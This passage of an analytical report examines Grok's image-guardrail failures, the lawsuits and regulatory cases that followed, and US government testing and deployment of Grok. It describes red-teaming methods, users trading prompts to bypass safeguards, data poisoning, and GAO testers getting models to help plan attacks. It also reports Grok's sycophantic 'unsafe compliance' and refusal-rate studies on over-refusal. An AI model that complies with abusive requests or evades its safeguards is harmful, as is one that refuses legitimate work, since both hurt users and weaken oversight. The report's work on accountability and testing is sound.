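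The states rely mainly on how the companies described and configured Grok. According to Virginia, xAI promoted it from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject. Grok's published system prompt, the instructions it receives before any user's message, allegedly told it to assume good intent and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Oregon points to Grok Imagine's "Spicy" mode, which turned AI-made images into sexualized video clips. It also alleges that Grok lacked adequate red teaming before release, adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, and independent evaluation (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

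SpaceXSI blames users, accusing them of "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and going to great lengths to get around its safeguards. The company says it promptly tightened its protections and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. It also says classifiers now screen every prompt before generation and every output afterwards.

There is good evidence that xAI deliberately made Grok more permissive than its rivals about sexual content, since the company advertised this and released a "Spicy" mode. But a company can allow adult content while blocking edits to photos of real people, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone at xAI chose to let users undress real people. Internal messages might settle the question if the lawsuits make them public.

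There is stronger evidence that xAI could have foreseen the abusive images than that it planned them. The company added one-click editing of other people's photos to a system with loose rules on sexual content, on a social network with hundreds of millions of users. In the Reuters test, rival chatbots declined the same requests that Grok granted, so workable guardrails existed at the time. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, neglect alone could explain much of what happened.

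The states' argument looks better supported than it is because they have made it before. In a January letter signed by both Virginia and Oregon, the attorneys general wrote that the ability to create such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug" (quoted in Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). Rankin also notes that the two lawsuits draw heavily on news reports about Grok, so they add less new evidence than readers might expect from their length.

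According to Oregon's figures, X and xAI together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the US reporting hub, in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the rise as a sign of weak safeguards, but it could also mean that the companies detected more existing abuse. The reports also cover suspected exploitation in general, not only pictures made by Grok.

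Oregon also makes the more damaging allegation that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 such reports since 2025, but that fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, because the rest lacked information investigators needed. If so, reporting offenders to the authorities, one of the last safeguards, initially worked less than a tenth of the time.

Some users did get round the safeguards, as the company says. Virginia itself says that users openly traded prompts for this purpose, and accuses the companies of responding too slowly. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents of sexualization, which found that users substituted terms to get past the safeguards. But most of the evidence is of people simply asking, which points to a more basic problem with the guardrails than users evading them. During the surge, users made their requests in public posts, and in every case that the Delft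 team confirmed, the reviewer judged the request to be explicit.

Whether the company acted promptly is a matter of judgment. It restricted the tool to subscribers about 11 days after the surge began and announced the block on revealing edits five or six days after that. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted an average of about 270,000 sexualized images a day over those first 11 days. X could have switched off image editing on its own platform while it worked on a fix. Virginia argues that charging for the tool instead "simply made that generation profitable".

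SpaceXSI's claim about classifiers applies to November 2026, and the company has published no test results to support it. The company says its protections are designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people, which is narrower than X's January promise to stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. A system could meet the November standard and still produce the underwear and swimwear edits that made up much of the original surge.

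Because both cases rest on consumer law, the courts may not have to decide why the guardrails were weak. The states mainly need to show that the companies misled people about them. Virginia says that X's January statements about the new limits were "false, deceptive or misleading". The limits had some effect, but X told the public that they prevented edits that Grok's account was still making weeks later. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the conduct and an order against further violations. Oregon seeks similar remedies. Neither court has ruled on the claims.

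### The Canadian, British and EU cases

Of the three, only Canada has reached a conclusion. Its privacy commissioner opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January under PIPEDA, the country's privacy law for private companies, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 11 June the commissioner found that both companies had broken the law and that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy.

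This finding supports part of the states' case because it comes from a regulator that investigated for five months. It concerns what the companies failed to do and doesn't establish that they wanted the result. The commissioner recommended that they suspend the tool until they had proper protections, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. In June, BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that xAI had agreed to only some of the recommendations and that the commissioner considered the violation ongoing.

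Privacy law suits this kind of case well. It requires a company to have valid consent to use someone's personal information, so the commissioner didn't have to decide how much skin a picture must show to count as intimate.

On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into the company that runs X. The act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom therefore has little power over images that someone makes privately in the standalone Grok app, where the January limits had the least effect. Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, the same months as the Delft study.

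The case was still open when Ofcom last updated it on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator found a gap in X's age checks for pornography, which X then fixed. The gap was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making findings on them, to focus on illegal content such as CSAM and intimate image abuse. It has not issued provisional findings. If it does, X will be able to respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

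The European Commission opened its formal investigation of X under the DSA in early 2026. The case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce the rules it already has. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item".

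Vergnolle concludes that every version of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to fall under the duty. X might argue that Grok is a separate product and doesn't belong in those reports, but that would be hard to defend for an account that replies inside X's own threads. The Commission's decision will matter to any platform with a built-in image generator. If the duty covers such tools, the company has to examine their guardrails before harm occurs, and regulators can penalize a poor assessment without proving how many images got through.

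## What government and defence agencies tested and deployed

While regulators in Canada, Britain and the EU investigated Grok's public tools, the US General Services Administration (GSA) and Department of Defense were buying versions of Grok for government staff. The GSA buys goods and services for other federal agencies. The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order. Both agencies announced their purchases, but most of what outsiders know about their test results comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

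| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews Grok and other language models | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards xAI a contract worth up to $200 million | Official |
| September 2025 | GSA offers Grok 4 to all federal agencies | Official |
| September 2025 | GSA finds that Grok 4 meets its guidelines | Unnamed GSA official |
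| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens its AI portal, GenAI.mil, and says Grok will join it | Official |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeats the plan in a speech at SpaceX | Official |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees to let Grok into classified systems | News reports |
| February 2026 | Details emerge of a critical GSA report on Grok | Internal document quoted in the press |
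| 31 August 2026 | Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil open on GenAI.mil | Official |

### How GSA tests models

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a free platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agency buys one. At the launch, GSA listed chat, code generation and document summaries as the platform's main functions. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that Grok would not be among them.

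A model goes through three evaluations before it joins USAi, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. The first checks safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red teaming. USAi also gives the models bias scores, which users can compare. Each agency gets its own copy of the tool, and GSA can't see data from other agencies' copies, so it may not learn of a failure there unless someone reports it.

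Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the testing method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers run a model first without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

That comparison is useful for Grok because its most notorious text failure seems to have come from its system prompt. In July 2025, the chatbot posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on X after someone apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. A tester can learn how much of the behaviour comes from the model itself by changing only the instructions.

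GSA accessed Grok 3 through Microsoft's cloud service and ran it within its own infrastructure, so it was testing a language model without the X account or the image editor that failed a few months later. Whitman also said that GSA approves "model families" and would evaluate Grok 3 and 4 together. Approving a family saves work, but it could let in an untested later feature, such as image editing.

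A GSA-affiliated user was also developing a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF in GSA's public code repository, with a guide that covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it used other red-teaming tools. None of these accounts of GSA's testing mentions generated or edited images.

### One approval and one warning

In September 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced that any federal agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for a promotional price of 42 cents, under an agreement that runs until March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 a year for their models. GSA described the Grok models as "advanced reasoning models" and did not list image generation among the features.

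The announcement contained no test results, but an unnamed GSA official described the testing in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team had tried to reproduce the antisemitic replies, tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause of the failures. It gave the results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The official gave no miss rate, number of prompts or passing score, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the guidelines were.

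After the deal, GSA kept Grok off USAi because its internal safety testing was unfinished, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a summary of a Fast Company report. Agencies could therefore buy Grok before their staff could try it on USAi, which GSA had built for trying models first. A GSA spokesperson had told FedScoop that a model's absence from USAi was not a final decision against it.

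The warning became public in late February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted an internal GSA report's finding that Grok's safety failures went beyond edge cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter said safety concerns were the main reason Grok was still missing from USAi. They also said GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the site. The logo appeared, but the site offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

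Futurism's summary of the same article adds that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

"Unsafe compliance" means granting requests that a system should refuse, as Grok also did with images in January. But an "unguarded configuration" is probably something like Whitman's first test, which ran the model without a system prompt. If so, the report describes the model before it has the instructions and checks of a finished product. That result should greatly worry an agency that builds its own tool on the bare model, but it is less informative about a packaged product such as Grok for Government, whose checks could make up for some of the weakness.

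This may also explain why GSA reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. The September decision followed tests for hateful replies and bias, while the later report assessed how readily Grok complied with unsafe requests in general. The team may also have tested new versions in between. GSA's response does little to resolve the apparent conflict. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency rigorously evaluates all frontier models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures.

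Few civilian agencies seem to have used Grok. The American Bazaar reported in May 2026 that Reuters had found it in only three of more than 400 federal AI uses documented for 2025. Those three mostly involved tasks such as drafting documents.

### Objections inside the national security agencies

The earliest known warning came from the NSA. According to the Journal's sources, in a classified review in November 2024 the agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The result discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The review came more than a year before the surge of sexualized images, and the people who described it spoke of language models and security. It is not publicly known whether the NSA also looked at images.

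The Pentagon's AI office had doubts about Grok under the Biden administration and declined to pursue any use of it. People familiar with that decision told the Journal that xAI made it hard to trace the model's training data, had weak guardrails and did too little red teaming. Oregon's lawsuit later made a similar allegation about red teaming. The two accounts may be independent, but neither includes test results.

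The office changed course in July 2025, when it gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts of the same size. A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition and lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts.

Some Pentagon staff continued to object. Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, led a team that circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. He left in February 2026. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. When the Journal asked him about this, he pointed to a public post praising his team.

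People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said that in recent tests it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which manipulated or inaccurate data corrupts what a system relies on. But officials had found Grok good at playing an adversary, which is useful in war games. Both that strength and the "unsafe compliance" in GSA's report could arise because Grok follows instructions more readily than other models.

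### Grok's route to GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a single website through which more than 3 million military and civilian personnel can use commercial AI models. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced the site's opening on 9 December with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. According to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Hegseth wrote to staff that he expected all of them to "log in, learn it" and start using it immediately.

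The Pentagon announced on 22 December that Grok would join GenAI.mil in early 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI's Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*. The surge of sexualized images began a week later. Hegseth still repeated the plan at SpaceX in January, the month regulators began opening cases over the images.

By late February the plan had expanded to classified work. The Journal reported an agreement that week to admit Grok to classified systems. The agencies had issued their warnings before the agreement, according to Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which quotes the opening of the Journal's article. xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had refused such terms for Claude, on which the military had relied until then. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell,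 called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* described Grok as already part of GenAI.mil in February, but this seems to have been premature. On the morning of 31 August, Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not announced a formal deployment of Grok. Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil launched later that day, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, although some accounts date the launch to September.

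The Department of War said it was adding Grok because it expected immediate productivity gains and wanted to avoid depending on one supplier and to promote "a vibrant American AI ecosystem". An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The department had reason to want more suppliers, since it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over terms and ordered Anthropic's products removed from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that those actions were illegal.

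When the department announced Grok's launch, it did not mention the model's sexualized images, GSA's report or the NSA's review. The only approval it cited was accreditation at Impact Level 5, the department's cloud-security standard for controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but still needs protection. A system that meets the standard should keep that data safe, but the standard does not measure whether the model refuses requests for prohibited images.

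The security tests that officials described had the same emphasis. A former defence official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment for each model. The NSA then looks for ways for attackers to get into that environment or for the model to get out of it. The official called the process "arduous", and preparing ChatGPT Mil took from February to August. The tests described are sensible for a tool that handles sensitive documents, but they don't check whether a model would generate an image of a colleague in underwear on request.

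### Whether the government versions make images

For most of these products, officials have not said publicly whether image generation is switched on.

| Product | Image generation in official descriptions |
|---|---|
| USAi | Not listed; chat, code and document summaries are |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, through GSA | Not listed |
| Gemini for Government, through GSA | Listed, along with video |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Part of the general product; not confirmed for this platform |
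| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Not listed; more features to follow |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Not listed |

The evidence is strongest for Google's product. GSA (2025) announced that its agreement with Google would give agencies "video and image generation capabilities", and Google Cloud describes the package the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in February 2026 that GenAI.mil could produce images. Gemini was probably the only model available there at the time, so if the magazine was right, the images probably came from Gemini. But the Pentagon can turn features off in its own version, and the magazine's one sentence on the subject isn't official confirmation.

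For ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War listed chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, "with additional features sequenced over time", which could include image generation. For Grok, it listed reasoning modes, workspaces, projects and reusable "playbooks", but neither image generation nor the real-time information from X that had been promised earlier. A short press release can omit existing features, so these lists are only moderate evidence that neither product generates images.

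Almost all the uses that officials mention involve text. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes an Army corps in which nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce a complete order for an exercise in six weeks. That work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials from the Pentagon and OpenAI told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

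If someone switches image tools on, results from the public products may not apply. A defence official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil is "separate from the commercial model", so its miss rate could be higher or lower than the rates in OpenAI's system cards. Its rules may also differ. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in both the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the military version would still refuse, for instance, a lawful but very gory picture.

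The Navy and Marine Corps, which had to move to GenAI.mil by the end of April 2026, forbid users from entering personally identifiable information. This probably includes photos of recognizable sailors, so the rule would limit the abuse of colleagues' photos if users followed it. Military Times does not describe any software that enforces it.

### Questions from Congress

In a letter dated 9 February (U.S. Senate, 2026), six Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Richard Durbin, John Hickenlooper, Raphael Warnock and Jon Ossoff, asked Hegseth what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk of Grok producing sexual content. They also asked whether the department had reviewed the earlier incidents before Hegseth's speech at SpaceX, whether it had compared Grok with other systems, and who outside the department could see its prompts and outputs. They wanted answers by 2 March.

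Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote separately on 15 March, after the reports about classified access. She mentioned the estimate of 3 million sexualized images as background, but asked mostly about leaks, data poisoning and targeting mistakes. She requested the agreement with xAI and summaries of the GSA and NSA concerns, and asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process. Her deadline was 30 March.

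Warren's request for the test records is probably the most useful of these, because the records would show which product the department tested, how it was configured and what it was tested for. Neither letter includes the simpler question of whether the military's version can make or edit images at all. Any replies the department sent would be better evidence than its press releases, especially on whether anyone compared Grok's guardrails with those of its rivals.

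Others had objected earlier. Warren questioned the $200 million contract in September 2025, according to SecureWorld (2026), and House Democrats wrote to GSA that summer. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes three letters that urged the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal systems. More than 30 organizations signed the third, in February 2026. Public Citizen has campaigned against Grok throughout, and its statement relies on the Journal's reporting, not its own tests.

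### Outside testing and other governments

In a test of text rather than images, investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to Dille (2026) in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

In March 2026 GSA announced a partnership on AI testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center will provide tools, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on testing in real federal work. The partners also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This could fix one weakness of the Grok decisions, that nobody outside GSA knows what score a model needed to pass. The announcement covers AI models in general and does not mention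 image generators.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to prototypes of its safeguards and to versions of its models with some guardrails removed. Testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and switch off individual protections to examine the others. The work focused on biological misuse, but the same access would work well for image generators, because testers could measure what each check misses and whether two checks miss the same images.

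Foreign governments' best-known decisions about Grok concern its use by the public. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked it, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 in a criminal investigation that covers illegal images. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, contrasts such enforcement with Washington's inaction. The contrast is fair regarding enforcement, but none of those steps was a decision about whether a government's own staff should use Grok. A country could prosecute X over its public image tool and still buy a text-only version of Grok for its civil service.

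## Does an image guardrail failure make a system unfit for defence use?

Critics of the US purchases don't accept that a government can separate a company's public image tool from the products it sells to agencies. The fullest case comes from Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, an essay from early 2026 that calls on agencies to stop using Grok until they complete a safety review. Senator Warren and a coalition led by Public Citizen make related arguments. No single critic sets out the argument in exactly this form, but together they amount to the following:

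1. The public product's image guardrails failed at scale, and failures continued after the company promised repairs.
2. This reveals something about how the developer tests and corrects its systems, not just about one product setting.
3. The government version shares the public product's model or the developer's process.
4. Defence work needs the quality that failed.

Therefore the military should not deploy the system without independent testing or, on a stronger version of the argument, should not deploy it at all. Branch defends the weaker conclusion, since a suspension would end if Grok passed the review. Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* goes further in places and argues for removing Grok completely from the government-wide contract.

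### From failed images to a faulty process

Premise 1 has the best evidence. Grok posted millions of sexualized images in January 2026, and the Delft researchers found more on X after the company had announced technical restrictions. Branch argues that xAI's assurances aren't credible if the fix failed, and that its standards are too low for public administration if the fix worked on only some products.

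The main weakness of this evidence is its age. The Delft data end in March 2026, and SpaceXSI says that classifiers now screen every prompt and output. Without a published test of those classifiers, the evidence supports premise 1 only for Grok as it was in early 2026, so a buyer in December would need a new measurement.

Premise 2 is harder to establish because a company that advertises a "spicy" chatbot may be able to block sexual images but choose not to. On that view, the January surge shows what xAI wanted from a consumer product, and a customer who wants stricter rules can ask for them.

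This objection is much stronger for the period before X's announcement than after it. Once X had promised that Grok's account would stop putting real people in revealing clothing, every such edit was a failure by the company's own standard. Perhaps xAI could not enforce the rule, did not try hard enough, or did not check the results. Any of these should worry a customer who has to rely on the company's word about its safeguards.

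Branch also cites an earlier warning, Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, after which Musk acknowledged that it could be "too compliant to user prompts". Similar failures in text and images suggest a common cause, but Grok doesn't comply with every request. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote as realistic military requests a model might refuse. Grok 4 refused 45.1 percent of them, the same share as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Refusing legitimate questions doesn't show that Grok would refuse dangerous ones, but the result fits limits that vary by subject better than a general inability to refuse.

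Premise 2 could also rule out every supplier. Mindgard reported that OpenAI's fixes for gory and sexualized images failed too, and *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how federal investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms to plan attacks. Branch replies that governance "is not comparative in that sense", so one company's flaws don't excuse another's. That is a good reason to test Grok whatever its rivals do, but a weaker reason to ban it, because staff who lose one model will probably use another, and the department then needs to know which is worse. The Reuters test suggests that Grok was worse on sexualized edits of real people.

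### From the public product to the government one

The best support for premise 3 comes from the Pentagon. Its December 2025 announcement of the agreement with xAI, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, described the coming systems as "based on the Grok family of models". xAI also decides how to train those models and when they are ready.

But two products built on one model can behave very differently. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reports that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 text-based attack scenarios against Grok 4 in July 2025. With no system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.42 percent for safety, compared with 18 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a short set of safety instructions, like those an ordinary software company might write, Grok's score rose to 98 percent. SplxAI's lead researcher concluded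 that Grok could act responsibly but needed "strict marching orders".

SplxAI offers a tool for strengthening such instructions, so it benefits from the finding. A determined attacker might also adapt to the new instructions in ways that a prepared set of attacks doesn't capture. Still, a difference of almost 98 percentage points means that a bad result for the bare model is a poor guide to how a finished product will perform, and that a good result for one configuration gives little assurance about another.

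A government version may also have protections that a public chatbot lacks. An employer can connect each request to a named employee, keep logs and discipline people for misuse. The government version can also leave out the image tool. If Grok for Government cannot make images, the public product's image miss rate does not directly apply to it, and critics have to base their argument on the process behind both products.

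### What defence work needs

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what failed. If the system failed to recognize sexualized pictures, it lacked an ability that much defence work doesn't require. The Department of War gives supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff as examples of what Grok will do on GenAI.mil, and neither task requires that ability.

The critics have a better argument if the system lacked control, meaning that no one could set a limit on it and enforce that limit. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, makes this connection between weak guardrails and risks to troops and classified systems. President Trump's own policy, set out in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires AI for national security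 to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. X's attempt to stop the clothing edits met neither standard.

Control matters more as the work becomes more dangerous, and Grok's military use goes well beyond paperwork. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the "Grok Gov Model" with enabling US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). The administration used the statement to defend an xAI data centre in a pollution lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance. Stanley also said the model had functions tailored to military planning, which supports the view that it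 differs from the public chatbot. Neither claim shows how often the model makes mistakes, and an image test can't show that either.

More refusals would not necessarily make such a system safer, because refusing to answer a lawful and urgent question can also put people at risk. In a test by FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent. The researchers chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. But they point out that soldiers may need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

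In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the models rarely refused to answer. The researchers had reviewed the questions to remove violent content, which probably explains much of the low refusal rate. The refusals tended to concern high-consequence matters, such as when troops may open fire. Wrong answers were a bigger problem. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent, so even the best model got roughly one question in 20 wrong. A model with excellent image guardrails could still give bad advice about matters such as the treatment of detainees.

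Independent testing is justified if the public failures make a serious weakness in the government version plausible, because tests can establish whether it exists. A complete ban requires good evidence that the weakness carries over and matters for every use the department has in mind, which the image failures alone don't provide.

### The case for all lawful uses

Pentagon officials want AI companies to make their models available for all lawful uses. They developed this position in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not images, but it affects any guardrail a supplier builds in.

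Their central argument is about who should make the rules. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that Congress, the president and government agencies already decide what the military may do. He called it "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He also argued that nobody can list every legitimate exception in advance, telling Pirate Wires, a technology publication, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department".

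Officials also worry about depending on a supplier that could withdraw or weaken a tool during a war. Michael raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military, according to Fortune (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

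Michael told reporters, "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". He accepted that if the military used AI unlawfully, "that's on us", according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*.

Hegseth had made the position official in January 2026, in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026). He gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts, and told officials to choose models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release. He considered moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

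Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that existing law had not caught up with some uses of AI and that current systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The military's existing rules on autonomous weapons, which Michael could cite in response, don't make the software more accurate. The privacy group EPIC makes a related complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accuses the president's memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

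The two sides disagree less about image guardrails than it might seem. Sexualizing a colleague's photo is not a military application, so Hegseth's memo gives no reason to remove a guardrail against it. A contract that allows all lawful uses determines which restrictions the supplier may impose, but it doesn't show how well the product follows those that remain.

"Lawful" is also too broad a standard for an office image tool, since many sexualized edits of adults are legal. The department would have to set stricter rules and make sure the software could apply them. Michael's willingness to take responsibility is reasonable, but a commander can't judge a risk that nobody has measured. The argument for speed is also weaker here than in combat, because waiting a month for a tested image editor would do the military very little harm.

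### Three test cases

Different kinds of misuse and mistakes make different premises matter. None of the three cases below describes a known incident.

**Harassment of a colleague.** A member of a unit uploads a photo of a colleague to a workplace image tool and asks for a sexualized version. This case supports premise 4, because a defence workplace needs the same guardrail that failed on X. Premise 3 is also especially important here. The public failures are direct evidence about the workplace tool if it uses the public version's image model and checks, but they provide almost no evidence about this risk if the platform has no image tool.

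Named accounts and logs would probably deter many people and help investigators, but they wouldn't stop the person who requested the picture from getting it. The department could reduce the risk much more by turning off edits to photos of people while keeping the rest of the chatbot. The case supports testing or restricting one feature rather than removing the whole system.

**An analyst with violent photographs.** An intelligence analyst asks a system to brighten photos of people killed in an explosion, to help identify the weapon. A strict guardrail might refuse, as Gemini and GPT sometimes did with neutral edits to unsafe pictures in EditSafetyBench. A permissive model could be better for this task, which weakens premise 4 if the premise means that defence systems should refuse more often.

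However, the analyst needs control over what the system changes. A generative editor redraws the picture, so it might alter a wound or a fragment of metal while brightening the scene. Ordinary photo software would be safer. The relevant test is whether the system accepts the permitted request and preserves the evidence. Grok's record with bikini edits is little help in judging either.

A press officer could use an image generator to make a realistic picture of a rescue operation, then publish it in an official release as a photograph of the real event. The picture would contain no nudity or gore, and the request might be acceptable if the officer labelled the result as an illustration. Checks for prohibited content could all work correctly and still allow it.

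This case weakens premise 2 as an argument against xAI in particular. The generators in FVH-Bench rarely refused requests for pictures with harmful uses, so this weakness is common to many developers. The case also supports premise 4 in a broader sense, because official communication needs protection against deceptive images. But much of that protection has to come from the press office, which should check where each picture came from before publishing it. Metadata about a picture's origin would help if it stayed attached.

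### What adequate assurance would contain

The department should test the version its staff will use, with the same model, system prompt, checks and tools. Independent testers should be able to see which layer blocked a request. They also need test requests that resemble the department's work, including violent photographs and ordinary pictures of colleagues.

The results should include both the miss rate and the wrongful refusal rate. GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to the Department of War. Suppose each of them made one image request a week and 1 request in 10,000 was prohibited. These traffic figures are invented, but they show why both rates matter:

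| Error rate | Result per week |
|---|---|
| Miss rate of 1% | About 2 prohibited images |
| Miss rate of 82%, as in the first Reuters batch | About 140 prohibited images |
| Wrongful refusal rate of 5% | About 85,000 blocked legitimate requests |

A department that looked only at the harmful images the guardrail missed might make the tool nearly useless to its staff. If it looked only at refusals, it might overlook the harassment. The department should set different limits for each task, because wrongly refusing an intelligence request does much more harm than wrongly refusing a birthday card.

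The tests needn't be enormous. If a guardrail has no failures in about 300 independent trials of one kind of request, testers can be fairly confident that its miss rate for that kind is below 1 percent. Each additional kind would need another 300 trials.

Testers should repeat their tests after every significant change, including a new system prompt, because SplxAI's results suggest that a few dozen lines of instructions can matter as much as a new model. When an image tool is turned on, they should test it fully, even if the department has already approved the chatbot.

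Finally, a named official needs the power to suspend the system or one of its features, based on limits the department set in advance. The official's performance review should not depend on the product's popularity. Staff also need a way to report failures and another tool to use during a suspension, or the official may hesitate to act.

### What US rules require

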